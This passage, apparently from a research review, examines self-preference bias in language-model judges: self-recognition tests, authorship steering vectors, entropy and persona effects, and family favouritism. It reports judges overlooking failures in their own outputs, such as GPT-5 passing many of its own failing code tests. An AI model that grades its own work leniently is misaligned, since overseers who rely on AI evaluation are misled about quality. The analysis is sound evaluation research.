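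Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, adapted the security questions that companies use to check a customer's identity. They asked each of ten models to write questions that would help it tell its own answers from another model's. All ten models then answered a sample of the questions without knowing their purpose. The researchers threw out answers that named a model or its developer. Finally, each model saw a question with its own answer and one, two or four others, and had to pick its own.

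Some models did much better than chance at picking out their own answers, and others did much worse. Given two answers, Claude 3 Opus picked its own over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 picked its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. A model that couldn't tell who wrote what should score about 50%, so guessing doesn't explain a score of 30%. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the models were picking whichever answer they judged best. The models largely agreed on who wrote the best answers, and their ranking resembled public leaderboards, with GPT-4 as the clear exception. The overall pattern stayed the same when the researchers asked models which answer they preferred instead of which they wrote.

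Shared taste doesn't fully explain the numbers, though. The scores of Opus and GPT-3.5 add up to 118%, so on some questions each model claimed its own answer. The GPT models' preferences for their own summaries also add up to more than 100%. Either some recognition or a difference in taste could produce the excess.

Verbal habits explain some of the successes. Llama 3 70B tended to open with an introductory remark, such as a compliment or an expression of enthusiasm, and Opus often began with a partial refusal. When the researchers limited answers to 100 words, Opus recognised its own answers 62% of the time when they had neither habit and 82% when they had an introductory remark. Llama 3 70B's accuracy rose from 67% to 88% when its answer included a partial refusal. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro gained almost nothing from either habit. Across all ten models, the published figures average 50.5%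 for answers with neither habit and about 57% for answers with either one.

In another test, the researchers hid the questions and paired answers to different questions. Many models' scores moved towards 50%. This fits the explanation that models pick the answer they think is best, because it's hard to judge which answer is better without knowing the questions. A model that knew its own style should have been less affected.

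### Naming the author

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. In one task, a model read a single text and said whether it had written it. In the other, it picked the author from a list of all ten models.

When models picked a text's author from a list, they were right 10.3% of the time for one text length and 10.9% for the other, where random guessing would give 10%. Only five models ever named themselves on the short texts, and only four on the long ones. On the long texts, 97.7% of the answers named GPT and Claude models, which had written 40% of the texts. When asked whether they had written a text themselves, the models averaged 82.1% accuracy on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, below the 90% they would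 have scored by always answering "no".

Four models produced written reasoning that helps explain these failures. They often classed GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini as top-tier models and credited them with good writing. GPT-5 attributed one text to Claude because of the phrase "not merely X but Y", but the text was by Gemini, which uses "not merely" more than any of the others. GPT-5 also dismissed "gpt-5" as a made-up name on the grounds that no such model had been released. In the yes-or-no task, it leaned towards "no" on one text, reasoning that it shouldn't claim authorship without being certain.

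Bai and colleagues conclude that self-recognition isn't the main reason for self-preference, but their results support only a narrower claim, that these models can't or won't say they wrote a text. A model that names the same author every time scores exactly 10% on the list task, whatever it can detect. On the yes-or-no task, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 for its own texts and 0.1 for everyone else's will answer "no" every time and score 90%, even though its probabilities separate the two groups perfectly. A judge comparing two answers could use that difference without ever claiming to have written either one. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained commercial models to suppress self-recognition.

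### A chat model and its base model

Ackerman and Panickssery used a measure that avoids this problem. They showed Llama 3 8B one text at a time, asked whether it had written the text, and recorded the probability of "yes". They counted the model as correct if this probability was higher for its own text than for a human's text for the same task. A general tendency to say yes or no therefore cancels out, and guessing scores 50%.

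They tested two versions of the model. The base model had only been through pretraining, while Meta had trained the chat model further to answer users, a stage called post-training. They used four text collections. XSUM and CNN were news summaries, Dolly consisted of summaries and information drawn from Wikipedia articles, and in SAD the model continued a passage from sources such as Reddit.

| Collection | Chat model, % correct | Base model, % correct |
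|---|---|---|
| CNN | 57.2 | 50.0 |
| XSUM | 61.0 | 50.3 |
| Dolly | 52.3 | 49.5 |
| SAD | 65.8 | 48.5 |

The chat model beat chance on every collection except Dolly, and the base model didn't beat it on any. The researchers infer that the chat model learned what its own writing is like during post-training. However, the margins are modest, and the test compared the model's writing with human writing.

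When the chat model saw two texts side by side, it could tell its own from a human's in all four datasets, and from another model's in all except SAD. But its summaries were typically 1.5 times as long as the human ones on CNN and XSUM, and it tended to pick the longer text as its own. After the researchers trimmed every text to the same length, the chat model could still tell its writing from a human's, but mostly could no longer tell it from other chat models'. The base model also used length, but it wrongly treated longer texts as someone else's. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that the chat model's use of length may be genuine knowledge of how it writes.

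Most LLM judges compare answers from different models. If a judge can only tell assistant-like writing from human writing, recognition could explain why it favours chat models over people, but not why it prefers its own answer to another model's. Answers in ordinary use aren't trimmed to the same length, though, so a judge could still use length as a cue to recognise its own.

The researchers also looked for self-recognition in the chat model's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. They took 290 pairs of texts for which the model had correctly claimed its own text and denied writing the human's, and averaged the difference in activations between the two. This average is a steering vector, which can be added to or subtracted from the activations as the model runs. At the middle layers and the right strength, adding it made the model claim every text, and subtracting it made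 the model deny writing any of them. With the vector added, the model responded to a news report about election lawsuits with "I think that I wrote this!"

Removing the vector's component from the model's activations cut the share of texts it claimed to have written from about half to under 30%, but did not affect unrelated tasks. Adding the vector only to the words of one text in a pair could make the model switch its choice to that text. The model therefore seems to use this vector when it judges authorship. The texts that matched the vector most closely were cheerful and conversational, and those that matched its opposite were unpleasant or technical. The vector therefore seems to measure how much a text sounds like a chat assistant more than whether Llama 3 8B in particular wrote it.

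### Why the format changes the result

Much of the conflict between these studies comes from differences in how they test recognition. When a model judges one text at a time, its answer depends on how readily it claims any text as its own. GPT-4, for example, tended not to claim even its own summaries, although it could tell authors apart to some degree. Having the model compare two texts removes this problem, but it can then choose by quality, length or position.

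Position bias is hard to remove from tests of self-recognition. Davidson and colleagues found that Opus favoured the last answer and Llama 3 8B the first, and that these biases grew with the length of the answers. Gemini 1.0 Pro had no position bias with two answers but strongly favoured the last of three or five. Averaging over both orders works only when the bias is mild, because a model that always picks the first answer scores 50% even if it can recognise its own text.

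Scores also depend on whose text the model's own is compared with. A chat model can rule out human text fairly easily. Text from another chat model is harder to rule out, and a model may claim a stronger model's answer as its own because that answer is better. The 61% that Llama 3 8B scored against human summaries and the 30% that GPT-3.5 scored against Opus therefore measure different things. The tests closest to ordinary judging, which compare two models' answers to the same question, provide the weakest evidence that models recognise their own writing.

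### Whether the cue is perplexity

On the mixed account, a judge recognises its own writing by how predictable the text is. Ackerman and Panickssery tested this by computing the chat model's perplexity on both texts in each pair. They then correlated the ratio of the perplexities with the ratio of the probabilities the model gave to having written each text. If the model relied on perplexity, the correlation would be clearly negative, because it would be more likely to claim the text with lower perplexity. The correlations ranged from −0.04 to 0.16, and most were positive.

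The chat model didn't use perplexity to recognise its own writing, although it could have been right almost every time by choosing the more predictable text. In the SAD collection, its own continuation had lower perplexity than the human one in 99% of pairs, and the typical perplexity was about a ninth as high. This failure counts against the mixed account, at least for this model, but not against the familiarity account, because the researchers asked who wrote the text, not which text was better. A judge could favour predictable text without connecting predictability to authorship.

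G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that larger models respond to their own text in a way related to perplexity. They measured output entropy, which is how undecided a model is about the next token. It is 0 when the model is certain and about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when the model is split evenly between two tokens. Unlike perplexity, which depends on the probability of the token that actually comes next, output entropy depends on the whole spread of the model's predictions.

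Five chat models, four of them with at least 34 billion parameters, each read all five models' answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. Simpler text from one model couldn't explain this, because every reader would then have had its lowest entropy on that model's answers. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no such difference. The gap was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion.

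The gap was largest when the text appeared as the assistant's own turn in a conversation. A judge normally reads both answers inside the user's message, where Llama 3.1 70B's gap was smaller but still present. The effect also depends on how a model is trained. The researchers tested OLMo 3 32B, an open model, at successive stages of post-training. After the first stage, which trains the model on example answers, OLMo's entropy was lower on its own text only in the assistant's turn. The next stage, which trains the model to prefer the better of two answers, extended the effect to text in the user's turn.

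G. and Lindsey trace part of the effect to surprise, the negative log-probability of the token the model has just read. Let $H$ be the entropy of the model's prediction before it reads a token and $S$ the surprise of that token. The relative change in entropy afterwards is roughly

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\cdot\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta$$

When a model samples text from its own probabilities, surprise equals entropy on average, so the first term averages about zero. At the start of a chat reply, $\beta$ is strongly negative, so entropy falls even when the new token is exactly as surprising as expected. For web text without chat formatting, $\beta$ is close to zero. When the researchers altered activations to represent more or less surprise, entropy rose or fell accordingly.

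They then tested whether a model can report that a text isn't its own. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to "think of a food", began its reply with "Haggis is", and then asked it whether someone had started the reply for it. The model could often tell. They could reverse its verdict by replacing its stored representation of the question with one from a prompt that did or didn't ask about haggis. The part of that change along the directions for entropy and surprise had no effect on the verdict, and the rest reproduced the whole effect.

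G. and Lindsey suggest that this may reconcile Wataoka and colleagues' results on perplexity with those of Ackerman and Panickssery. If a model uses different mechanisms to respond to predictable text and to judge authorship explicitly, a judge could favour familiar text while basing its claims of authorship on something else. But this separation may not carry over to judging, because the haggis test lets the model compare a reply with what it was about to write, and a judge reading an answer in a new conversation no longer has the plan it had when it wrote that answer.

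### What "me" means to a model with several personas

The entropy effect also depends on the character a model is playing. When G. and Lindsey told all five models to act as pirates, each still had its lowest entropy on its own pirate text. In Llama 3.1 70B, entropy was lower when the model read text under the same persona it had used to write it, and lowest when that persona was the default assistant.

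*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) asked the same model to say who had written one-sentence news summaries and recorded the probability that it answered "Me". The probability was about 0.85 to 0.88 for the model's own summaries and nearly zero for human ones. But it was about as high for summaries written by its base model as for its own. It was also nearly zero for famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence, although the model had memorised them and its entropy on them was very low. So low entropy alone doesn't make the model claim a text.

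G. then had the model write summaries under other personas and asked the default assistant whether it had written each one. Across 10 personas, the probability of "Me" ranged from 0.89 for a librarian to 0.05 for a pirate. One of the best predictors was the entropy gap, which is the assistant's entropy on a persona's text minus that persona's entropy on the same text. Across a larger set of 22 personas, the gap's correlation with the probability of "Me" was −0.81, so the assistant tended to be less likely to answer "Me" when its uncertainty about a text was higher relative to that of the persona that wrote it.

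The pattern changed when the model judged authorship while playing a persona itself. Playing a pirate, it claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, but playing a dragon, it claimed the pirate's with only 0.30. For distinctive characters like these, the best predictor of a claim was how much easier the persona found the text than the default assistant did. G. proposes that the model is making an inference from likelihoods, which we can write as

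$$\frac{P(\text{me}\mid\text{text})}{P(\text{other}\mid\text{text})} = \frac{P(\text{me})}{P(\text{other})}\cdot\frac{q_{\text{me}}(\text{text})}{q_{\text{other}}(\text{text})}$$

Here $q$ is the probability that each possible author would produce the text. If a text is 20 times as probable under the model's pirate persona as under its default assistant persona, starting odds of 1 to 1 become 20 to 1 that the pirate wrote it. A memorised passage is highly probable under any persona, so the ratio stays near 1 and low perplexity is not evidence of authorship. The model can presumably also name the author of a famous passage, such as one from the Declaration of Independence.

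This suggests a different mixed account, in which a judge recognises text as its own when the text is more predictable to it than to some other writer. Such a judge wouldn't identify a bland answer as its own if any model would find that answer predictable. Given two answers matched on perplexity, the judge could still favour its own, as the recognition account predicts, whereas the simpler mixed account predicts an even split.

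The evidence for this version is thin for LLM judges. A judge normally acts as the default assistant, and G. found no fixed alternative that the default assistant compares a text against, either among the other 22 personas or in the base model. The entropy gap that predicted the assistant's claims uses the writer's own entropy, which the assistant has no obvious way to compute without knowing who the writer is. G. calls the inference account speculative and tested it on only one model.

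A steering experiment in the same paper complicates the idea that explicit recognition works separately from entropy. Pushing Llama 3.1 70B's activations towards low entropy raised the probability of "Me" to about 0.99 for both its own and human summaries, and pushing them towards high entropy lowered it to about 0.05 for both. But steering only the words of the summary never made the model answer "Me" for a human summary. Most of the effect came from steering the text before the summary. The steering seems to have changed the model's general tendency to claim authorship more than how it processes its own style.

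These studies therefore don't support the simple mixed account, in which low perplexity is the cue. They don't rule out a mixed account in which relative predictability is one of several cues. None of the three measured whether the model preferred the texts it said it had written.

### Steering a judge away from its own answers

*Breaking the Mirror* (Roytburg et al., 2025) describes an attempt to change a judge's preferences directly. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B compare its own summaries of XSUM articles with GPT-3.5's, and a panel of three unrelated models decided which summary was better. They classed Llama's vote as biased if it chose its own summary against the panel and correct if it agreed with the panel, and they separated correct votes for its own summaries from correct votes for GPT-3.5's. They discarded pairs where the verdict depended on the order of the summaries.

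They built steering vectors in two ways. One averaged the difference in activations between unbiased and biased verdicts. The other started with a small set of biased verdicts and adjusted a vector until it made the judge choose the rival's summary. They did both with prompts that hid who wrote the summaries and with prompts that named the writers. For comparison, they also tried a written warning about self-preference, and direct preference optimisation, a type of fine-tuning that here trained the judge towards the panel's choices. The table shows the share of votes each method reversed, using the vectors from prompts that hid the writers.

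| Method | Biased votes reversed | Correct votes for rival reversed | Correct votes for itself reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written warning | 0% | 88% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 8% | 11% |
| Averaged vector | 97% | 23% | 87% |
| Optimised vector | 97% | 50% | 47% |

Both vectors reversed 97% of the biased votes, but they also spoiled many correct ones. The averaged vector reversed 87% of the votes in which the judge had rightly chosen its own summary. A judge that always voted for GPT-3.5 would reverse every vote in both groups, so this vector did little more than push the judge towards the rival. If each of the three groups had 100 votes, the averaged vector would correct 97 votes and spoil 110, the optimised vector would correct 97 and spoil 97, and fine-tuning would correct 49 and spoil 19. Fine-tuning is the best remedy on these figures, but the researchers seem to have trained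 the judge on the same votes, so it might do less well on new ones.

According to the figures for the written warning, a reminder about bias left every biased vote unchanged and reversed every correct vote for the judge's own summary, which is hard to explain. The figures would make more sense if the last two columns of that row showed the share of votes that stayed the same.

Some of the biased votes may not have been mistakes. When people checked the panel's decisions, they agreed with the panel on 84.7% of the cases where the judge had rightly chosen its own summary, but on only 43.8% of the cases labelled as bias. People sided with Llama in most of those cases, so a method that reversed nearly all of the biased votes would often have made the verdicts worse by human standards.

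Barzdukas and colleagues take the success of the vectors as a sign that self-preference has a partly linear representation, meaning that a single direction in the activations captures some of it. But they didn't ask the judge who wrote the summaries, so that direction may have nothing to do with authorship. Ackerman and Panickssery changed which texts a model claimed to have written, but didn't ask which it preferred. Researchers could combine the two experiments by adding the authorship vector to the judge's activations as it reads a rival's answer, then asking which answer is better. If the judge came to favour the rival's answer, its belief about authorship would be a likely cause, although researchers would need to check that the vector doesn't also make text seem better written.

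## How judges treat text from related and unrelated models

If a judge prefers its own answers only because it finds them predictable, the preference should disappear when it finds another model's text equally predictable. Wataoka and colleagues reported this result for small models from 2023, after sorting the models' verdicts by perplexity. Researchers have since made similar comparisons with newer models, and others have studied how judges treat text from unrelated models and from other models made by the same developer.

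### Own and other text at the same perplexity

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 12 models used yes-or-no criteria to grade their own and one another's outputs on three benchmarks. In IFEval, models follow instructions such as "no commas", which a program can check. In LiveCodeBench, models write code, and each criterion is whether the code passes a particular test. HealthBench consists of medical conversations with human-written criteria, some of them subjective. HealthBench had no correct verdicts to compare against, so the researchers used the majority vote of five large models from different families.

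They measured bias by how often a judge overlooks failures. Of the criteria that model $G$'s outputs fail, let $O(J,G)$ be the share that judge $J$ marks as met. The harmful self-preference ratio is

$$\text{ratio}(J)=\frac{O(J,J)}{\text{average of } O(J,G) \text{ over models } G \text{ from other families}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the judge overlooks its own failures as often as other models' failures. Dividing the two rates removes the effect of general leniency, and a judge isn't penalised for praising its own good answers, because only failures count. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of the 337 tests that its own code failed (38.0%), compared with an average of 1.9% of the tests failed by code from other model families, so its ratio is about 20.

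The ratio is less informative for lenient judges. Google's small Gemma 4B overlooked 98.6% of its own failures on IFEval and 95.8% of other families' failures. Its ratio is 1.03, but even if it had overlooked all of its own failures, the ratio would have been only 1.04.

For the nine judges whose perplexities they could compute, the researchers also calculated the ratio within each quarter of the outputs, ranked by predictability, and separately for the judge's own outputs that it claimed or disowned. These are the ratios, with 95% intervals in brackets:

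| Benchmark | Most predictable quarter | Own outputs the judge claimed | Own outputs the judge disowned |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.94 (0.89–1.03) | 1.16 (1.06–1.29) | 1.09 (0.99–1.21) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 (1.10–2.61) | 1.88 (1.75–2.02) | 0.72 (0.67–0.78) |
| HealthBench | 1.03 (1.01–1.06) | 1.01 (0.99–1.03) | 0.78 (0.67–0.94) |

We can learn almost nothing from the other three quarters, because the judges' own outputs rarely fell there. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio is 17.63 in the third quarter, with an interval from 0 to 44, and 0 in the fourth. The scarcity of the judges' own outputs in these quarters supports the first half of the familiarity account, that a model's own text is predictable to it. Each model wrote a twelfth of the outputs, so if nearly all of a judge's own outputs fell in the most predictable quarter, they would make up about a third of it.

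The researchers conclude that self-preference doesn't disappear at equal perplexity, but the results differ across the three benchmarks. A simple average of the nine judges' overall ratios is 1.11 on IFEval, 1.79 on LiveCodeBench and 0.99 on HealthBench, though the researchers may have combined the judges differently in the table. On IFEval, a small self-preference seems to vanish once predictability is similar, as the familiarity account predicts. On HealthBench, there was no average self-preference to explain. A sizeable preference remains only on LiveCodeBench, and some of it may come from differences in predictability within the quarter.

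The split by claimed authorship seems to support the recognition account better. Compared with other families' code, judges on LiveCodeBench overlooked failures 1.88 times as often in their own code that they claimed, but only 0.72 times as often in their own code that they disowned. The researchers say this separates self-preference cleanly. But the judges may have claimed the code they thought was good. That would also explain why they were harsher on their own disowned code than on other families' code. A recognition bonus alone can't explain this, because judges should treat code they don't recognise like any other code.

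The figures also pool nine judges. If the judges with the strongest bias claim most of their own outputs, the pooled ratio will be higher for claimed outputs even if no judge treats claimed and unclaimed outputs differently. A better test would include the outputs that judges wrongly claimed. If recognition explains the bias, a judge that identifies another model's code as its own should overlook that code's failures too.

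### Mistakes the judge would make again

The largest ratios, on LiveCodeBench, may have little to do with style, because a strong model's failures tend to be subtle and harder for any judge to notice. One of several checks on this in the rubric study grouped outputs by how accurately all 12 judges had graded them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups reported for the strongest coding models, and was zero in the easiest. The ratio for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B fell from 5.97 overall to 1.13 in the hardest group, so difficulty explains much more of its apparent bias there than of GPT-5's.

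The researchers also compared GPT-5 with one strong rival at a time, using only the tests that both models' code had failed. GPT-5 missed its own failures 7.1 times as often as GPT-OSS 120B's, 5.5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 12.3 times as often as those of Alibaba's Qwen 3 235B.

These comparisons match programs by their test results, but two programs can fail the same test because of different bugs. If GPT-5 wrote faulty code because it misread the problem, it will probably misread the problem again as judge and find nothing wrong. It would then favour its own code because it repeated the mistake, even if the style were unfamiliar and it did not know who wrote the code. Roytburg and colleagues designed a check for this problem, using proxies that gave the same wrong answer, but nobody has run the equivalent here.

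A committee of judges gives a rough measure of how hard each model's failures are to spot. The researchers took the majority vote of five judges from different families, including GPT-5. The committee overlooked GPT-5's failures 4.18 times as often as those of models from other families. At least two judges besides GPT-5 must have been wrong each time, so judges that didn't write GPT-5's faulty code also miss its faults. Gemma 27B's own ratio is 1.03, which looks unbiased, but the committee's ratio for Gemma's code is 0.41. Gemma's failures seem to be easy for other judges to spot, yet Gemma misses them about as often as it misses other models' failures. Majority voting exaggerates differences in difficulty, so we can't use the committee's figures to correct the judges' ratios exactly, but they do show that a ratio of 20 overstates a strong model's bias and that a weak model can be biased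 even if its ratio is 1.

### Equally predictable answers in different languages

A judge's preference for its own language is a useful comparison because it could also be a preference for predictable text. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, judges compared a right and a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, often with one answer in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. The answers came from a professionally translated exam, so no judge had written any of them. The judges had instructions to ignore the language.

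A short exam option can have high perplexity for a model simply because the model would have phrased it differently. To reduce this effect, the researchers had each judge answer the question in its own way and had GPT-4.1 rewrite both options in that style. They then computed perplexity over only the words that stated the answer.

The correlation between the difference in log-perplexity and the judge's preference was about −0.3 to −0.4, so a linear relationship explains about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference (the square of the correlation). Some of that may not be bias. A judge that knows the right answer will find it more predictable and will also choose it because it is right.

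The researchers then compared pairs with the same perplexity difference. M-Prometheus-14B, the judge whose results they show in detail, was more inclined to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when both were in English. They also fitted one equation that predicted preference from perplexity alone and another that included the language as well. Adding the language improved the fit most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese.

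They warn that their perplexity figures are noisy, partly because they couldn't check GPT-4.1's rewritten answers by hand. Noise weakens the measured effect of perplexity and can make language look more important than it is. Even so, the result counts against the strongest version of the familiarity account, that low perplexity is the only reason judges favour familiar text. It can't show whether authorship also matters, because the judges read none of their own answers.

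### A preference for model-written text in general

Judges might also favour any model-written text, whichever model wrote it. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, separates this shared taste from self-preference by re-analysing data from Laurito and colleagues (2025). They had people and five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) describe the same products, scientific papers and films. The models then chose between a human's and a model's description of the same item, seeing each pair in both orders.

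The five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human-written ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. For GPT-3.5's descriptions, the figures were 55% to 76% for the models and 29% for the human judges.

Self-recognition can't easily explain why Llama or Mixtral would choose GPT-4's text, unless they mistook it for their own. Familiarity can explain it if chat models find one another's writing more predictable than human writing. But a shared preference for polished sales prose would produce the same result, even if perplexity played no part.

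#### Isolating the own-model premium

Laurito and colleagues' design has each of the five models judging text by all five, which gives a table of 25 percentages for each type of item. Żatuchin models the share $y_{ij}$ of choices in which judge $j$ picked writer $i$'s text over the human text as

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is how much more judges overall favour writer $i$'s text than other model-written text, and $b_j$ is how much more judge $j$ favours model-written text than the other judges do. The bracket equals 1 when the judge and the writer are the same model and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma$ is the own-model premium. The term $e_{ij}$ is noise.

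Suppose two models, X and Y, both choose X's text 90% of the time and Y's 60% of the time. On average, the judges choose their own text (90 + 60)/2 = 75% of the time and the other model's text also 75% of the time, so the premium for own text is zero. X picks its own text far more often than Y's because X writes better text, and Y favours X's text by the same margin.

In a complete table, the estimate of $\gamma$ is the average of the own-text cells minus the average of the others. Each writer and each judge appears once in the own-text cells, so a strong writer or a judge that scores generously cannot bias the estimate. For products, the five own-text cells average 0.788 and the other 20 average 0.775, so the estimate is 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points.

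To find out whether chance could produce that difference, Żatuchin used a permutation test. He reassigned which judge counted as each writer's own model, in every one of the 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible ways, and recalculated the premium each time. If ownership doesn't matter, the true assignment should give an ordinary result. On products, 29 of the 120 assignments gave a premium at least as large as the real one, so the p-value is 29/120, or 0.24. These are the results for all three types of item:

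| Items | Own text | Other models' text | Premium | p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 0.788 | 0.775 | +0.013 | 0.24 | −0.026 to 0.053 |
| Paper abstracts | 0.605 | 0.615 | −0.010 | 0.74 | −0.046 to 0.027 |
| Films | 0.674 | 0.620 | +0.054 | 0.07 | −0.013 to 0.121 |
| All three combined | – | – | +0.019 | 0.14 | −0.008 to 0.046 |

A model favoured its own text more than any other judge did in only 4 of the 15 combinations of writer and item type. We would expect about 3 if it made no difference whether a judge wrote the text.

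Żatuchin also ran a more conventional analysis, a regression on 11,300 counts (one for each item and combination of writer and judge), which reached a different conclusion, with a highly significant overall premium (3.9 standard errors from zero). He rejects that result because the 25 percentages in each table vary, on average, about four times more than random sampling of individual choices can explain. This is because a judge's choices can change between runs of the same experiment. In three runs, GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's film summaries 54%, 66% and 70% of the time, while the number of invalid replies rose from 22 to 94 to 142. Thousands of choices from one unstable judge aren't thousands of independent pieces of evidence, so the cautious test seems right.

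Position bias can also distort the result for a single combination of judge and item type. Llama 3.1 70B picked its own product descriptions 63% of the time and other models' descriptions 83% of the time. But position decided 72% of its choices about its own descriptions and only 26% of its choices about the others. Among the items where it made the same choice in both orders, its own text did about 2 points better than other models' text. Żatuchin could make this check for only four combinations. On average, removing the choices that depended on position did not change the comparison between own and other text.

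#### What the missing premium rules out

Żatuchin simulated the experiment with premiums of different sizes to check whether it could have detected one. The combined test would have detected a true premium of 5 points 97% of the time, but the film test alone would have done so only 42% of the time. The combined test has an 80% chance of detecting a premium of 3.4 points, and he puts the upper limit on the real premium at about 4 points. The data therefore provide little evidence about smaller premiums. More choices from the same five models wouldn't help much, because much of the noise comes from differences between combinations of judge and writer. Eight models with 200 choices per combination would be slightly better than five with 3,000.

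The result challenges the familiarity account as well as the recognition account. Suppose a judge responds to perplexity as in the earlier toy model, with a weight of 1 on log-perplexity. If the human text has perplexity 12, the judge's own text 4 and other models' text 8, the judge will choose its own text over the human text 75% of the time and another model's text over the human text 60% of the time. The test would almost certainly have detected that 15-point premium for the judge's own text. If other models' text has perplexity 4.5, the premium is only 2.3 points, which the test could easily have missed. The familiarity account therefore fits these data if other models' descriptions were nearly as predictable to each judge as its own, or if predictability had only a weak effect on the judges' choices, but nobody measured the perplexities.

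Under the recognition account, the result means that these five models either gave their own text little or no bonus on average or didn't recognise it. Żatuchin points out that the data don't show whether the models could recognise their own text when asked. GPT-3.5 had trouble distinguishing its own summaries from other models' in Panickssery and colleagues' study, so the models here may rarely have recognised their own text. The five models also date from 2024 or earlier.

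The experiment also differs from ordinary judging because the judges never compared two models' texts with each other. A shared preference for model-written text can explain why models rate their own writing above a person's, but not why a model would rate its own answer above another model's, since the preference would favour both answers equally.

Żatuchin declares a business interest in the question. He runs Rankfor.AI, which measures how AI systems describe brands and sells the results. A company could write one text for all models if they favour the same style, but would need several if each model favours its own. The counts he used are public, so other researchers can check his calculations.

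#### Passages that repeat the model's own beliefs

Żatuchin applied the same test to results from Tan and colleagues (2024) and found a much larger premium. Tan and colleagues had four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2) answer questions using two passages, one retrieved from a collection of documents and one written by a model. They then measured how strongly each model favoured the model-written passage.

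The premium for a model's own passages was 14.8 points. Its p-value was 0.042 (1/24), the lowest possible with four models because there are only 24 ways to reassign them. Three of the four models favoured their own passages more than any other model did.

The premium for a model's own text probably reflects agreement with the content more than style. A passage that a model writes to answer a question contains the answer the model already favours, so the model tends to agree with the passage when it later judges it. The premium was large for text of this kind. In Laurito and colleagues' experiment, both descriptions came from the same facts, so a judge had much less reason to agree with one more than the other, and the premium was undetectable.

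The models also leaned towards passages by the other model in their family. The average lean was 0.595 for a model's own passages, 0.555 for passages by the other model in its family and 0.393 for passages by unrelated models. With only two families, this is weak evidence of a family effect (p = 0.17), but the effect is plausible because two Llama models trained on similar data probably share many beliefs.

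### How judges treat their siblings

*Who Judges Matters* tests same-family preference more carefully. Four judges, one each from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families, compared those families' answers to 194 open-ended prompts. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts in total.

As with the own-model premium, comparing different judges' votes on the same answers shows how much each judge favours its own family. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the vote, while the other three judges gave them 54.4%. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7%, while the other three gave them 42.1%. Both judges therefore favoured their own families by 7.6 points. The Gemma judge favoured its family by 8.4 points and the Llama judge by 3.4, for an average of 6.7 across the four judges. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the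 other three is misleading because the families' answers differ in quality. The Qwen judge gave the other families an average of 46.0%, so it appears to have a bias of 16 points, but Qwen's answers were the strongest in the panel. The Yi judge gave the other families 50.1%, so it appears to have no bias, but Yi's answers were the weakest.

The researchers tested whether differences in quality explained the preference. Two people compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing who wrote them, and agreed on the better answer in 266. For the pairs that could be matched with verdicts from all four judges, adding the human choice to the statistical model left the family effect essentially unchanged. The human choices were noisy, but adding them would probably have reduced the effect if the judges had just been rewarding better answers. A broad measure of how similar two texts were in meaning and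 style didn't predict the verdicts.

Adjusting for predictability reduced judges' preference for answers from related models. Over the first 400 characters of each answer, the judge's perplexity was about 2 for answers from its own family and about 4 for the others. Without predictability in the statistical model, the family effect would have turned an even contest into a 57% to 43% win for the judge's relative. With predictability included, the win would have been about 53% to 47%. We would expect this drop if judges favour familiar text, though a common cause remains possible. The remaining three points could reflect shared beliefs, features of style that perplexity misses, or judges mistaking a sibling's text for their own.

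Some of these judges may have been grading their own answers instead of a sibling's. The paper says no judge scored its own output, but it doesn't specify whether the large or the small model in each family wrote the answers. It reports a preference in both the large judges (6.7 points) and the small ones (4.6 points). If one size wrote all the answers, the judges of that size were grading their own.

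The 6.7-point figure may also understate the family preference. In 55.4% of pairs, the judge chose a different winner when the order of the answers changed, and the researchers counted these pairs as ties. Judges with fixed preferences and independent random errors would reverse their choice at most half the time on average, because the chance of a reversal is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing the preferred answer each time. Some judges must therefore have chosen by position, which hid any preference they had on those pairs. Among pairs where the judge made the same choice twice, the family preference was 21.1 points, but this isn't a corrected estimate because that group overrepresents consistent judges such as Qwen.

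#### Siblings in the medical rankings

Ansari and colleagues included two models from each of four developers. Judges ranked the two answers from their own developer's models 1.27 places higher than judges from other developers did, which is close to their 1.22-place preference for their own answers. The researchers say they can't tell from this whether a judge favours the other model from its developer, because the 1.27 figure includes each judge's ranking of its own answer.

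But the two figures together do give an estimate. For an average answer, let $o$ be the number of places by which its own model ranks it higher than the six judges from other families do, and let $s$ be the same number for its sibling. The family figure averages the two. The own-answer figure compares the model with seven outside judges, one of which is the sibling. Therefore

$$\frac{o+s}{2}=1.27 \qquad\text{and}\qquad o-\frac{s}{7}=1.22$$

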